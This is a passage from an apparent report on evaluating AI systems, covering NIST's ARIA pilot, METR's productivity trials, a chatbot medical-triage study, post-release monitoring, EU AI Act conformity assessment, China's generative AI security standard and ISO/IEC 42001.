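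NIST (2025) collected some of this information in a pilot evaluation of AI applications. It asked red teamers how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked, how much effort they had put in and whether they had caused any harmful outputs outside the assigned scenario. It also asked whether successful attacks were obvious. A tester who gets a travel application to recommend an invented museum may not realise that the museum doesn't exist.

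### The ARIA pilot

The pilot was the first round of a NIST programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Five organisations submitted seven applications, as Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. NIST tested them in three scenarios, each of which stood in for a more serious risk:

| Scenario | What people use it for | What red teamers tried to make it do | What it stands in for |
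|---|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Learning about a series | Reveal plot twists | Leaks of private, proprietary or dangerous information |
| Meal Planner | Planning meals around dietary needs | Include prohibited ingredients | Risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias |
| Pathfinder | Planning a trip | State false travel information with confidence | Confident falsehoods |

An application also broke its rules if it withheld something it was allowed to say, so it couldn't pass by refusing everything. The stand-ins let NIST study these risks without exposing anyone's private data. But an application that keeps plot twists secret may not keep medical records secret, and the pilot didn't test whether it would.

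NIST tested the applications in three ways. In model testing, an engineer ran scripted prompts, such as asking the meal planner for Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs, then for versions suitable for a vegetarian, someone with a nut allergy and someone with coeliac disease. In red teaming, testers tried to make the applications break their rules. In field testing, people planned meals around their own preferences and kept talking to the meal planner until they had what they needed.

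Seven annotators then labelled 508 dialogues, and the testers filled in questionnaires. The annotators could read each conversation in full, but in 111 of 964 risk assessments they answered "unable to determine" when judging whether an application had broken its rules.

NIST combined the labels and questionnaires into a Contextual Robustness Index, which runs from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, explain the calculation for three of the applications, using 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and 196 annotated sessions. They first summarised the answers to each question. From these they calculated one score for users' perceptions and another for annotators' labels, and averaged the two for each kind of testing. The overall score is the highest of the three results. For the meal planner, the scores were:

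| Kind of testing | Users | Annotators | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted prompts | – | 6.30 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 3.05 | 3.74 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.03 | 3.56 | 2.80 |
| Overall (the highest) | | | 6.30 |

Taking the highest score keeps good results in one kind of testing from masking bad results in another, but it also means that one small test can determine the overall result. The meal planner's score of 6.30 came entirely from the scripted prompts, where Greenberg and colleagues say the high scores came from small samples. The field testers' score would have had to rise from 2.03 to above 9.04 to change the overall result.

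Greenberg and colleagues suggest three reasons why the application did so much worse in the scripted tests than in the field testers' opinions. The field testers may have missed problems that annotators noticed, the application may handle single scripted prompts badly, or the script may not have resembled real meal planning. Some of the prompts do look odd without an earlier answer to refer to. One begins "Actually, this is what I meant", and another is a complaint that the ingredients don't include cheese.

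The field-test scores of 2.03 from users and 3.56 from annotators are easier to compare because both groups judged the same kind of conversation. Most of the gap comes from differences in how the scores were calculated and what they covered, so it is weak evidence that users overlooked risks that trained annotators could see. The published item scores show that NIST used the median of the users' five questions but the mean of the annotators' seven items. With means for both, the users' score would be 2.46. The annotators' mean also includes a score of 7.42 for superfluous information, which the users' questions didn't cover. Without that item, the annotators' score would be 2.92.

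Users gave the higher risk score on the dietary rules themselves, at 3.33 against 2.50. But 3.33 is probably the answer "disagree" converted to a ten-point scale, which would mean that the typical user said the meal planner had not contradicted their dietary needs.

The TV application's scores are even more sensitive to the choice of average. Its field testers appeared to see more risk than the annotators, at 5.00 against 3.58, but using means for both groups lowers the testers' score to 3.33 and reverses the order. The pilot therefore shows that the two groups can be compared, but it doesn't establish how far they disagree. Greenberg and colleagues had no estimate of the uncertainty in the scores, which is one reason they don't rank the models. NIST also warns against comparing scores between applications that did different tasks, and says in its programme design that it doesn't set a passing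 score.

According to NIST, field testing with enough people can show what users were exposed to, and how often and for whom using the system helped or did harm. Nineteen people are too few to reveal rare harms. The questionnaire also asked how likely they were to prepare the recommended meal, not whether they cooked it or how it turned out. Even a hospital that tracked its patients at home for a week couldn't tell from a field test alone whether they would have managed as well with the ordinary letter.

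### Developers who felt faster

A controlled trial answers that question by randomly assigning people or tasks to groups with or without the system. If the groups are large enough, other differences between them should roughly balance out.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran such a trial with experienced software developers in early 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen developers listed real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI use on each of 246 tasks, with equal probability. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

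The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI than without it. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts also expected a reduction, with economists predicting 39% and machine-learning experts 38%.

The developers also reported their own working times, but those reports are easier to trust than their estimates of the benefit. A developer only has to keep track of how long a task took to report a working time, but has to imagine doing the same task without AI to estimate the benefit. A patient who says that the discharge assistant helped is making the same kind of guess.

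Becker and colleagues fixed the list of tasks before assigning them. Earlier trials had used measures such as lines of code, which AI can increase just by writing longer programs. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, several of them specific to this setting. They warned that the result didn't show that AI is useless elsewhere or that later models would slow the same developers down.

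Later models probably don't. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who did more than 800 tasks:

| Trial and developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

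Both of the later intervals include zero, so the figures alone don't establish that AI made developers faster. But METR thinks they understate the benefit, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do unaided. (The pay had also dropped from $150 an hour to $50.)

Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others. AI saves 25% of the total time. If the developer holds back three of the tasks that AI would speed up, a trial of the other seven will show a saving of only 14%.

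Some of this may have happened in the first trial too. A developer who took part in it wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they had left out tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

Many developers now run several AI agents at once, which makes it hard to say how long any one task took. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial has become unreliable. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) also found a speed-up in ordinary work, using records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity, but output rose by less because the colleagues who had to check the code became a bottleneck. With AI agents, reviews took longer and a larger share of the changes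 needed revision. A developer who judges an agent by how quickly it produces code may not notice the extra time reviewers spend checking it.

In METR's latest trial, a pilot published on November 30 as *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Giving everyone the same task stops participants from choosing which tasks to submit, and nobody has to work without AI. However, the trial can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

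So the slowdown has probably gone, but it is unclear whether developers still overestimate the benefit. In a survey by METR (2026), 349 technical workers reported that AI made them a median of three times as fast. They reported a smaller median increase in the value of their work, 1.4 to 2 times depending on the wording. Both can be true if, for example, someone uses AI to build a low-value dashboard in an hour instead of a week.

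METR has some reasons to think the answers are too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. But the first trial was the only study METR knew of that compared measured and self-reported gains for the same people on the same measure, so nobody can simply subtract 40 percentage points from what developers say today.

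### Chatbots and medical decisions

Trials can also show whether people benefit from a model that does well on its own. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people in the United Kingdom to imagine having a medical problem at home, such as a sudden, severe headache. They had to choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered.

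Three doctors had written ten such scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group could use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. Each person did up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group.

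When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. For people using the same models, the figures were below 34.5% and 44.2%. These people were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

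Participants who used chatbots chose the right course of action about 43% of the time, but people without chatbots did about as well. Without this control group, the chatbots might have looked useful, because 43% is more than twice the 20% expected from guessing among the five options.

The transcripts show that relevant conditions were missed at two points. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition about 69% of the time on average when talking with participants, compared with 95% when they had the full scenario. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and the participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Second, many participants who had received a correct suggestion did not include it in their answer. Only 34.0% of the conditions that the models suggested were correct, compared with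 38.7% of those in participants' final answers, so participants were hardly better at picking out the right ones.

The models were sometimes at fault as well. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues tested medical exam questions and simulated patients, which a hospital might hope would reveal such problems at lower cost. The models' scores on exam questions about the same topics were largely uncorrelated with how well people did. When another AI model played the patient, the results were better than with real people, varied in a less realistic way and were only weakly related to the human results.

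The participants weren't ill, and someone with a real headache may describe it more carefully or be too frightened to describe it well. The models were also well behind today's. A newer one might prompt users for the missing symptoms, and the change in METR's results is a reason not to assume the figures still hold. Better exam scores wouldn't show that patients would do better with a newer model, because the models in the trial already had enough knowledge to do much better than the people who used them. The hospital would need to run a new trial with its own patients and the version it intends to use.

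### Reports after release

Once patients use the assistant, they will discover failures nobody thought to test for. Suppose several patients call to say they can't find the second page of their letter, and it turns out that the assistant's page break looks like the end of the document on one kind of phone. A red team looking for leaked records wouldn't have found this, and neither would a pharmacist reading printed copies.

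Like a successful attack, a confirmed complaint proves that a failure is possible, and it also shows that the failure happened to someone in actual use. But complaints don't show how common the failure is. If the hospital receives 12 complaints in a year, about 120 patients had the problem if one affected patient in ten complains, and about 1,200 if one in 100 does. Complaints may also double because the assistant got worse, because more patients started using it or because the hospital made the complaint button easier to find.

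The hospital can get a better estimate by using each complaint to identify a fault to look for. Staff can check a random sample of letters for that fault, or have a program search all of them if the fault is easy to recognise. Either method gives the hospital the denominator it was missing. It still has to follow up with patients to find out how many were harmed, because some will have found the second page on their own.

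Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report, explain why testing before release isn't enough. Tests mostly take place in controlled settings, models can respond differently to the same input, and putting a system into a new workplace can have consequences that nobody expected. The report draws on three workshops and 87 papers, and divides monitoring into six kinds:

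| Kind of monitoring | What it asks about the discharge assistant |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Are its letters still accurate? |
| Operational | Is it available when patients need it? |
| Human factors | Can patients understand it and see what it is doing? |
| Security | Can anyone attack or misuse it? |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it leave people better off? |

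Patients' reports help with some of these much more than others. Patients will notice an outage or a confusing letter straight away but are unlikely to notice someone copying their records. A hospital that relied on complaints would learn a lot about the assistant's availability and little about its security.

Methods for this monitoring are still immature. Practitioners at the workshops repeatedly asked for guidance on field studies and incident tracking, and Rao and colleagues list poor sharing of incident information among the main obstacles. If one hospital finds the missing second page and tells nobody, every other hospital with the same assistant has to wait for its own complaints. The report also leaves open how often to monitor, how much work to ask of users and when a person should check automated findings.

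Evaluators also have to decide whose reports to collect. Dai (2026), in *Who is the public?*, wants AI evaluations to use feedback from the public, and distinguishes three groups that the word might mean, one of which is users. Dai has studied posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, and thinks they provided useful information about ChatGPT's users and what they cared about in the period studied. But ChatGPT users are a very particular part of the public. Records of their conversations also leave out much of the context, such as why someone asked a question and what they did with the answer.

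Researchers can also get feedback from people who take part in studies and polls. They can ask these people exactly what they want to know, but the setting is less natural and the participants may be unusual. Dai notes that academic studies typically pay up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 US states, and that it is hard to know how this affects who takes part. Dai trusts polls for rough judgments, such as whether a population feels good or bad about AI. At Dai's August 2026 workshop, one speaker showed polls in which AI experts and Claude users were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. A company that listened only to its own users would miss that difference.

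Dai's last group is anyone who wants to make a report. Researchers choose the people and questions for studies and polls, whereas an open reporting system lets people raise whatever concerns them. Their reports can't be taken to represent the population, but they can come from people who would never appear in the usage records. If the hospital puts its feedback button only inside the booking agent, it will hear from patients who got appointments, but patients whose appointments the agent cancelled will need a phone number to report the problem.

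## Conformity assessment in law and technical standards

Suppose the hospital also wants software that ranks applicants for nursing jobs, and the maker reports that nine in ten recruiters who tried it would recommend it. Under the European Union's AI Act, ranking job applicants is a high-risk use. Once the high-risk rules apply, the maker will have to show through a conformity assessment that the software meets the Act's requirements before selling it. The recruiters' approval does very little to show this, because they seldom meet the applicants the software ranks low and so can't tell whether it is turning away good nurses.

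### Which systems need an assessment

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes hiring, exam grading, credit scoring and biometric identification. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product such as a lift, or is itself a product such as a medical device, and another EU law requires an outside assessment of that product.

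The discharge assistant's status depends largely on its intended purpose. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, includes the definition of this term, which covers what the maker states in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. If the maker offers the assistant only for rewording letters, it may well fall outside both categories and need no conformity assessment under the Act. If the maker advertises that it can assess new symptoms, it is probably a medical device and may be high-risk. A patient who asks about chest pain could get the same answer in either case.

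### The procedures in Article 43

Article 43 determines who carries out the assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it in July 2026.

| High-risk system | Procedure | Who decides whether it conforms |
|---|---|---|
| Most uses in Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit scoring | Internal control (Annex VI) | The maker |
| Biometric systems in Annex III | A choice of internal control or a notified body (Annex VII) if the maker has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body | The maker or the notified body |
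| Products under the laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | The product law's own procedure, with the AI Act's requirements added | Usually a notified body |

A notified body is an outside assessor that a national authority has approved to assess conformity. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard written at the European Commission's request to help companies comply with a law.

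Under internal control, the maker of the hiring software checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it designed and monitors the software as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration and applies the CE mark. Nobody outside the company has to see the software first. *Article 43* allows the European Commission to require assessment by notified bodies for these uses too at a later date, after considering how well internal control prevents harm and whether there are enough assessors.

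Assessment by a notified body is much more thorough. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, with full access to the training and test data where relevant. It can demand more evidence, and it must run adequate tests itself if the maker's tests don't satisfy it. It can inspect the trained model only when all other reasonable means of checking have failed. After issuing a certificate, it audits the maker periodically and may test the system again. No step in Annex VII involves the notified body asking users whether they like the system.

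Product laws use many different conformity assessment procedures, some of which suit AI poorly. Jacobs and colleagues, who work at Germany's accreditation body, found that several of these procedures include no mandatory audit of the maker's quality management system. An assessor might therefore examine a product closely without checking how the company handles updates or complaints. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) largely closes this gap by adding a quality management assessment and later audits to the product procedures.

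Jacobs and colleagues also object that an AI safety component isn't high-risk if the product it belongs to needs no outside assessment. Adding AI to such a product may make it much more dangerous without changing its legal class. The Omnibus leaves this rule in place. It also narrows the definition of a safety component to exclude AI used only for purposes such as convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

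The assessment applies to a particular version. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, which addresses the problem of suppliers changing a model after a hospital has tested it. If a system keeps learning from its users, changes that the maker specified in advance and documented in the original assessment don't count as a substantial modification. Article 15 also requires makers of such systems to guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the data the system learns from. For example, if the hiring software learned from recruiters' choices among the people it had shortlisted, it would never learn about the good nurses it had left out.

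### What the maker has to show

Articles 8 to 15 set requirements for high-risk systems on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, instructions, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 also requires a quality management system, which must include procedures for design, testing, data management, monitoring and incident reporting, and define who is responsible for what.

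Article 9 requires makers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose, so they have to decide what counts as success before they see the results. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and makers have to state that level and its metrics in the instructions. Annex IV, which lists the contents of the technical documentation, requires signed and dated test reports and an explanation of why the chosen metrics are appropriate.

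The maker of the hiring software might decide in advance that the software must wrongly exclude no more than 5% of qualified applicants. The maker then runs the software on the files of 1,000 past applicants whom experienced recruiters had judged qualified. The software excludes 35 of them, or 3.5%, with a 95% upper bound of about 4.6%, so it passes.

This test depends on recruiters' judgments of who was qualified. If the recruiters had undervalued foreign diplomas, software that did the same would score well. Article 10 requires makers to look for such biases in their data.

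### Whether user approval can satisfy a requirement

None of these articles makes users' approval a test of compliance. People's judgments can still provide evidence for several of the requirements:

| Requirement | What the maker has to show | What people's judgments can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | The remaining risks are acceptable | Testers and affected people can reveal risks the maker missed |
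| Data (Article 10) | The data suit the intended purpose | Experts can label examples and look for bias |
| Instructions (Article 13) | Deployers can understand the output and use it properly | Deployers can say what confused them |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | People can monitor the system and override it | Trials can record whether they notice errors |
| Accuracy (Article 15) | Accuracy is appropriate for the purpose | Experts can judge outputs against a fixed standard |

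Article 13 requires instructions to be comprehensible to deployers, the organisations that use a system, such as the hospital. Deployers' opinions come closer to settling this requirement than any other. Even so, a test of whether staff can follow the instructions would be better evidence than a rating, since the Turin readers felt more confident about their discharge letters without getting better at finding the appointment.

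A maker could also try to include satisfaction in its measure of performance. The Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, and a draft European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), notes that findings about performance can be qualitative. The text doesn't rule out users' ratings as part of the evidence. But the maker has to explain why its metrics are appropriate. That would be difficult for the hiring software, because its purpose is to find suitable nurses and recruiters can like software that does this badly. Even where satisfaction is a reasonable measure of performance, it can't replace the evidence on risks, data or cybersecurity.

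Deciding whether the remaining risks are acceptable takes human judgment, but the maker makes that decision. For most uses in Annex III, the maker chooses the threshold, runs the test and decides whether the result is good enough.

### Human oversight, field trials and monitoring

Human oversight is different from human feedback, although the same person often provides both. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions.

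A recruiter who moves a rejected applicant back onto the shortlist is exercising oversight. If the software records the change and its maker studies it, the record is also human feedback. Oversight doesn't always leave a record, though, and people who answer a survey can give feedback even if they have no power to change a decision.

A low number of overrides doesn't show that the software is accurate. Suppose it wrongly rejects 50 of 1,000 applicants, and recruiters review every rejection but reverse only five of these mistakes. The log will record five overrides, but 45 good applicants will remain wrongly rejected. The maker could test the oversight by planting mistakes, as the hospital can with wrong doses.

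Article 60 allows makers to test high-risk systems in real-world conditions before putting them on the market. The market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices products on sale, must approve the test plan. Participants normally have to give informed consent, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's outputs. A test can last up to six months and can be extended once by another six. These rules first covered only the uses in Annex III, and the Omnibus extended them to AI in products under Section A of Annex I, which include medical devices.

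Users' reports from a closely supervised trial can reveal problems that a laboratory test would miss, but such a trial is rarely large enough to establish a very low failure rate.

Once the system is released, Article 72 requires the maker to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime. The Act defines this monitoring as collecting and reviewing "experience gained from the use of AI systems", which includes complaints and ratings. The maker collects them to find out whether it needs to correct anything. If a complaint leads the maker to discover a serious incident, such as a death or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, the maker must generally notify the authorities under Article 73.

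People can also complain directly to the authorities under Article 85. A rejected nurse who suspects that the software discriminates can complain without being its user or having an account with its maker. The complaint can prompt an investigation, but the authority still has to establish whether the software breaks the law.

### The timetable and the missing standards

Most of this isn't yet in force for high-risk systems. The rules for the uses in Annex III were due to apply from August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them:

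| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| September 2, 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance and template for monitoring plans |
| December 2, 2027 | Requirements for high-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring |
| August 2, 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in products under Annex I |
| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Other high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply need to comply only if their design later changes significantly. A private clinic could therefore keep using older hiring software that has never been assessed.

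The European Union attributes the delay partly to the late preparation of technical standards. The Act uses general terms such as "appropriate level of accuracy", and standards give companies something more specific to work with. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it accurately reflects the law, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. If a maker follows the standard, authorities then presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity").

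Only one standard written for the Act's high-risk requirements has reached that point. EN 18286, on quality management, was adopted on July 12, 2026, and its status as a harmonised standard took effect on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. EN 18286 covers Article 17. It sets out how the maker of hiring software should organise its work, but not how many good applicants the software may reject. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from the European standards bodies that published the standard, therefore exaggerates when it says "This standard changes everything."

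EN 18286 also doesn't give makers of biometric systems a choice of procedure. They can use internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards for the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, and it covers none of those. If the rules applied today, all these makers would need a notified body.

The other standards are still in preparation. In July 2026, *AI ACT and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), from Luxembourg's standards authorities, listed drafts on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias and datasets. An international standard on measuring the accuracy of language-processing systems was also unfinished. Anyone assessing written discharge letters therefore still has to choose a method and justify it.

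To speed up the work, the standards bodies allowed some drafts to skip the final vote if the earlier consultation went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that in such cases the committee will address comments from the consultation in the standard's next version. The law firm CMS reports that several members of the responsible committee warned that the faster process could undermine consensus. Their concern seems reasonable, since an error raised during the consultation could remain in the published standard until the next version. Without the standards, though, every company would have to interpret the Act's general terms for itself.

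### General-purpose models

The discharge assistant probably runs on a general-purpose model from a large AI company. The Act regulates these models separately. They don't go through the conformity assessment in Article 43, and no notified body approves them before release. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

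Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. They also have to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Annex XI requires them to document, among other things, evaluation results, any internal or external red teaming, and changes made to the model through alignment and fine-tuning. RLHF would fall under that last item, so developers would have to describe it, but having used RLHF doesn't show that the model is safe.

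The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance. Its possible safety measures include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and filtering the model's inputs and outputs. Developers have to consider whether such measures will still work when people try to defeat them, and can't assume they will just because the model behaves well with ordinary users.

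Under the Code, qualified independent evaluators should also test models with systemic risk, unless a model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or the developer has searched early enough and found no suitable evaluator. Outside evaluators are less likely to share the developer's assumptions, but they can find only what their access and time allow.

The Code lists end-user feedback as a source of information after release, along with anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding bugs, and public leaderboards. Rankings like Arena's can therefore be used in monitoring, where a surprising result might prompt an investigation, but the Code doesn't treat a high ranking as proof that a model's risks are acceptable.

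The hospital would learn little about its discharge letters from compliance with these rules. The Code concentrates on large-scale dangers, including help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control over AI. A model with excellent safeguards against all of these could still copy the wrong dose into a letter. If the assistant is high-risk, its maker has to assess the whole system, including the model, for its intended purpose.

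### China's test with a fixed pass rate

China's national standard for the security of generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, sets a numerical threshold instead of letting the maker choose one. It took effect in November 2025. In one part of the test, people inspect a random sample of at least 1,000 of the service's outputs, and at least 90% must pass.

The standard developed from TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. The document's test draws questions from a bank of at least 2,000, covering 31 risks that include political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Keyword filters and automatic classifiers check further samples of at least 1,000 outputs each, also with a 90% pass rate. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse and no more than 5% of a sample that it should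 answer, so it can't pass by refusing everything, as in NIST's pilot.

The inspectors' feedback serves as the oracle. They judge whether each output breaks a rule, rather than which answer they prefer. Their judgments are therefore much more relevant to compliance than users' ratings are, but the result also depends on the rules. For example, an inspector who correctly applies a rule against politically forbidden content isn't measuring whether the answer is accurate or useful.

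If exactly 900 of 1,000 outputs pass, the estimated failure rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8% to 12%. The service has met the pass mark, but the result doesn't establish that its true failure rate is 10% or lower. To show that with 95% confidence, it could have no more than about 84 failures in the sample. The chance of passing depends on the true rate:

| True failure rate | Chance that at least 900 of 1,000 outputs pass |
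|---|---|
| 8% | 99% |
| 9% | 88% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 11% | 17% |
| 12% | 3% |

The test is good at rejecting services that fail much more than 10% of the time, but it is much less reliable close to that limit. Repeated attempts would weaken it. A service with a true failure rate of 11% would have about an even chance of passing at least once in four independent attempts, even if its maker changed nothing between them.

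These calculations assume that inspectors make no mistakes. If they notice only 60% of the bad outputs and never flag a good one, a service that fails almost 17% of the time will appear to fail 10% of the time.

An overall pass rate can also hide a complete failure on one risk. If the 1,000 questions were spread evenly over 31 risks, each would get about 32. A service could fail all 32 questions about privacy and still pass, as long as it failed no more than 68 of the others.

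The 10% failure rate applies to questions chosen to provoke bad answers, so it doesn't mean that one in ten ordinary conversations goes wrong. If one conversation in 1,000 contained a question like those in the test, a service with 100 million conversations a day would give about 10,000 bad answers daily.

Unlike the European approach, the fixed threshold prevents a maker from choosing an easy target for itself. Outsiders can also repeat the test and compare services. However, the same 90% applies whether a bad answer would cause embarrassment or death, and the test gives makers no reason to improve beyond it. Under the European approach, makers must choose a threshold that suits the intended purpose, which should lead to much stricter limits for dangerous errors, provided someone checks their choice.

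### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

AI companies can also obtain certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023 for AI management systems. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to run its work. The standard requires a company to assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, set objectives, keep records, audit itself and correct problems. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify companies.

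If the discharge assistant's maker has such a certificate, the hospital can conclude that an auditor examined how the company manages AI and found that it met the standard, within the scope stated on the certificate. For example, the auditor might have confirmed that the company investigates every report of a wrong dose. The certificate doesn't certify the model or show how many letters contain a wrong dose, so two certified companies could sell assistants with very different error rates.

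The certificate also doesn't establish compliance with the AI Act. BSI (2026), the British standards organisation, compared existing standards with Article 17 and concluded that they don't match its obligations as written. For example, it found that ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent to the Act's requirement for a regulatory compliance strategy that covers conformity assessment. EN 18286 exists partly to fill such gaps.

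### The case for assessing the process, and its limits

The best argument for examining a company's process is that tests can miss rare failures and apply only to one version of a system. An assessor who looks at how the company finds errors, approves updates and responds to complaints learns something about failures that haven't happened yet. A good process also leaves records, so an investigator can find out after an accident what the company knew and who decided to go ahead.

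It would also be hard to write one set of performance limits for every high-risk use. An error rate that is tolerable in software for sorting job applications might be disastrous in software for controlling a power grid. The draft CEN-CENELEC risk management standard therefore requires makers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but doesn't specify what level is acceptable.

That flexibility is also the main weakness, because a compliant process can produce an unsafe system. In the hiring test, the software wrongly excluded 35 of 1,000 qualified applicants and met its 5% limit. If 100 of those applicants had trained abroad and 20 of the 35 mistakes were among them, the software would have excluded 20% of the qualified foreign-trained nurses and less than 2% of the others. The maker set its threshold in advance, ran the test properly and documented the result, but the overall threshold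 it chose couldn't reveal such a difference between groups.

This process arguably didn't comply with the Act, since Annex IV requires accuracy figures for the specific groups on which a system is meant to be used. That requirement helps if somebody competent reads the documentation. A notified body might well ask about nurses trained abroad. Under internal control, only the maker's own staff have to check the system before release, and they have already overlooked the problem once.

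How much a good process improves safety is also uncertain. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that a development method's past successes add little evidence of extreme reliability, so process evidence can't establish such reliability by itself. The Act's procedures have no track record for high-risk AI because the requirements don't apply until December 2027.

The Act provides for cases where an assessment misses something. If a market surveillance authority finds that a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it can require the maker to remove that risk under Article 82. A complaint from a nurse who trained abroad might prompt the authority to investigate.

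## Weighing human feedback against other methods

The AI Act doesn't specify how a hospital should weigh patients' ratings, pharmacists' reviews and test scores when they conflict. NIST's voluntary guidance covers all three, treating people's judgments as one kind of evidence among several, and mostly leaves organisations to decide how much each kind should count.

### Human judgment in NIST's guidance

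NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) recommends that organisations consult domain experts, users and affected communities when they assess a system. Organisations should also give people a way to report problems and appeal against the system's decisions, and consider those reports in their evaluations. After release, domain experts should help check whether the system still works as intended. The framework also recommends that organisations demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable, so consultation doesn't replace testing.

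*Framing the Risk Management Framework*, by the US privacy group EPIC, recommends that an organisation record how its test setting differs from real use and what assumptions let one measure stand in for something else. For example, a hospital that uses satisfaction scores to measure understanding would have to explain why it expects the two to rise together.

NIST's framework leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable, and how widely to consult depends on that decision. One hospital could therefore interview 200 patients and another three, and both could say they had followed the framework.

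NIST's *Generative AI Profile* (2024) applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. It groups surveys and focus groups, field testing and red teaming together as "structured public feedback". Organisations can use this feedback to check whether a system works as intended and to check their other measurements. If a readability program rates a letter as simple but a focus group can't follow it, the hospital has reason to doubt the program's rating. NIST also warns against relying on anecdotes or on exams written for people. It leaves the organisation to decide whom to ask and what answer would stop a release.

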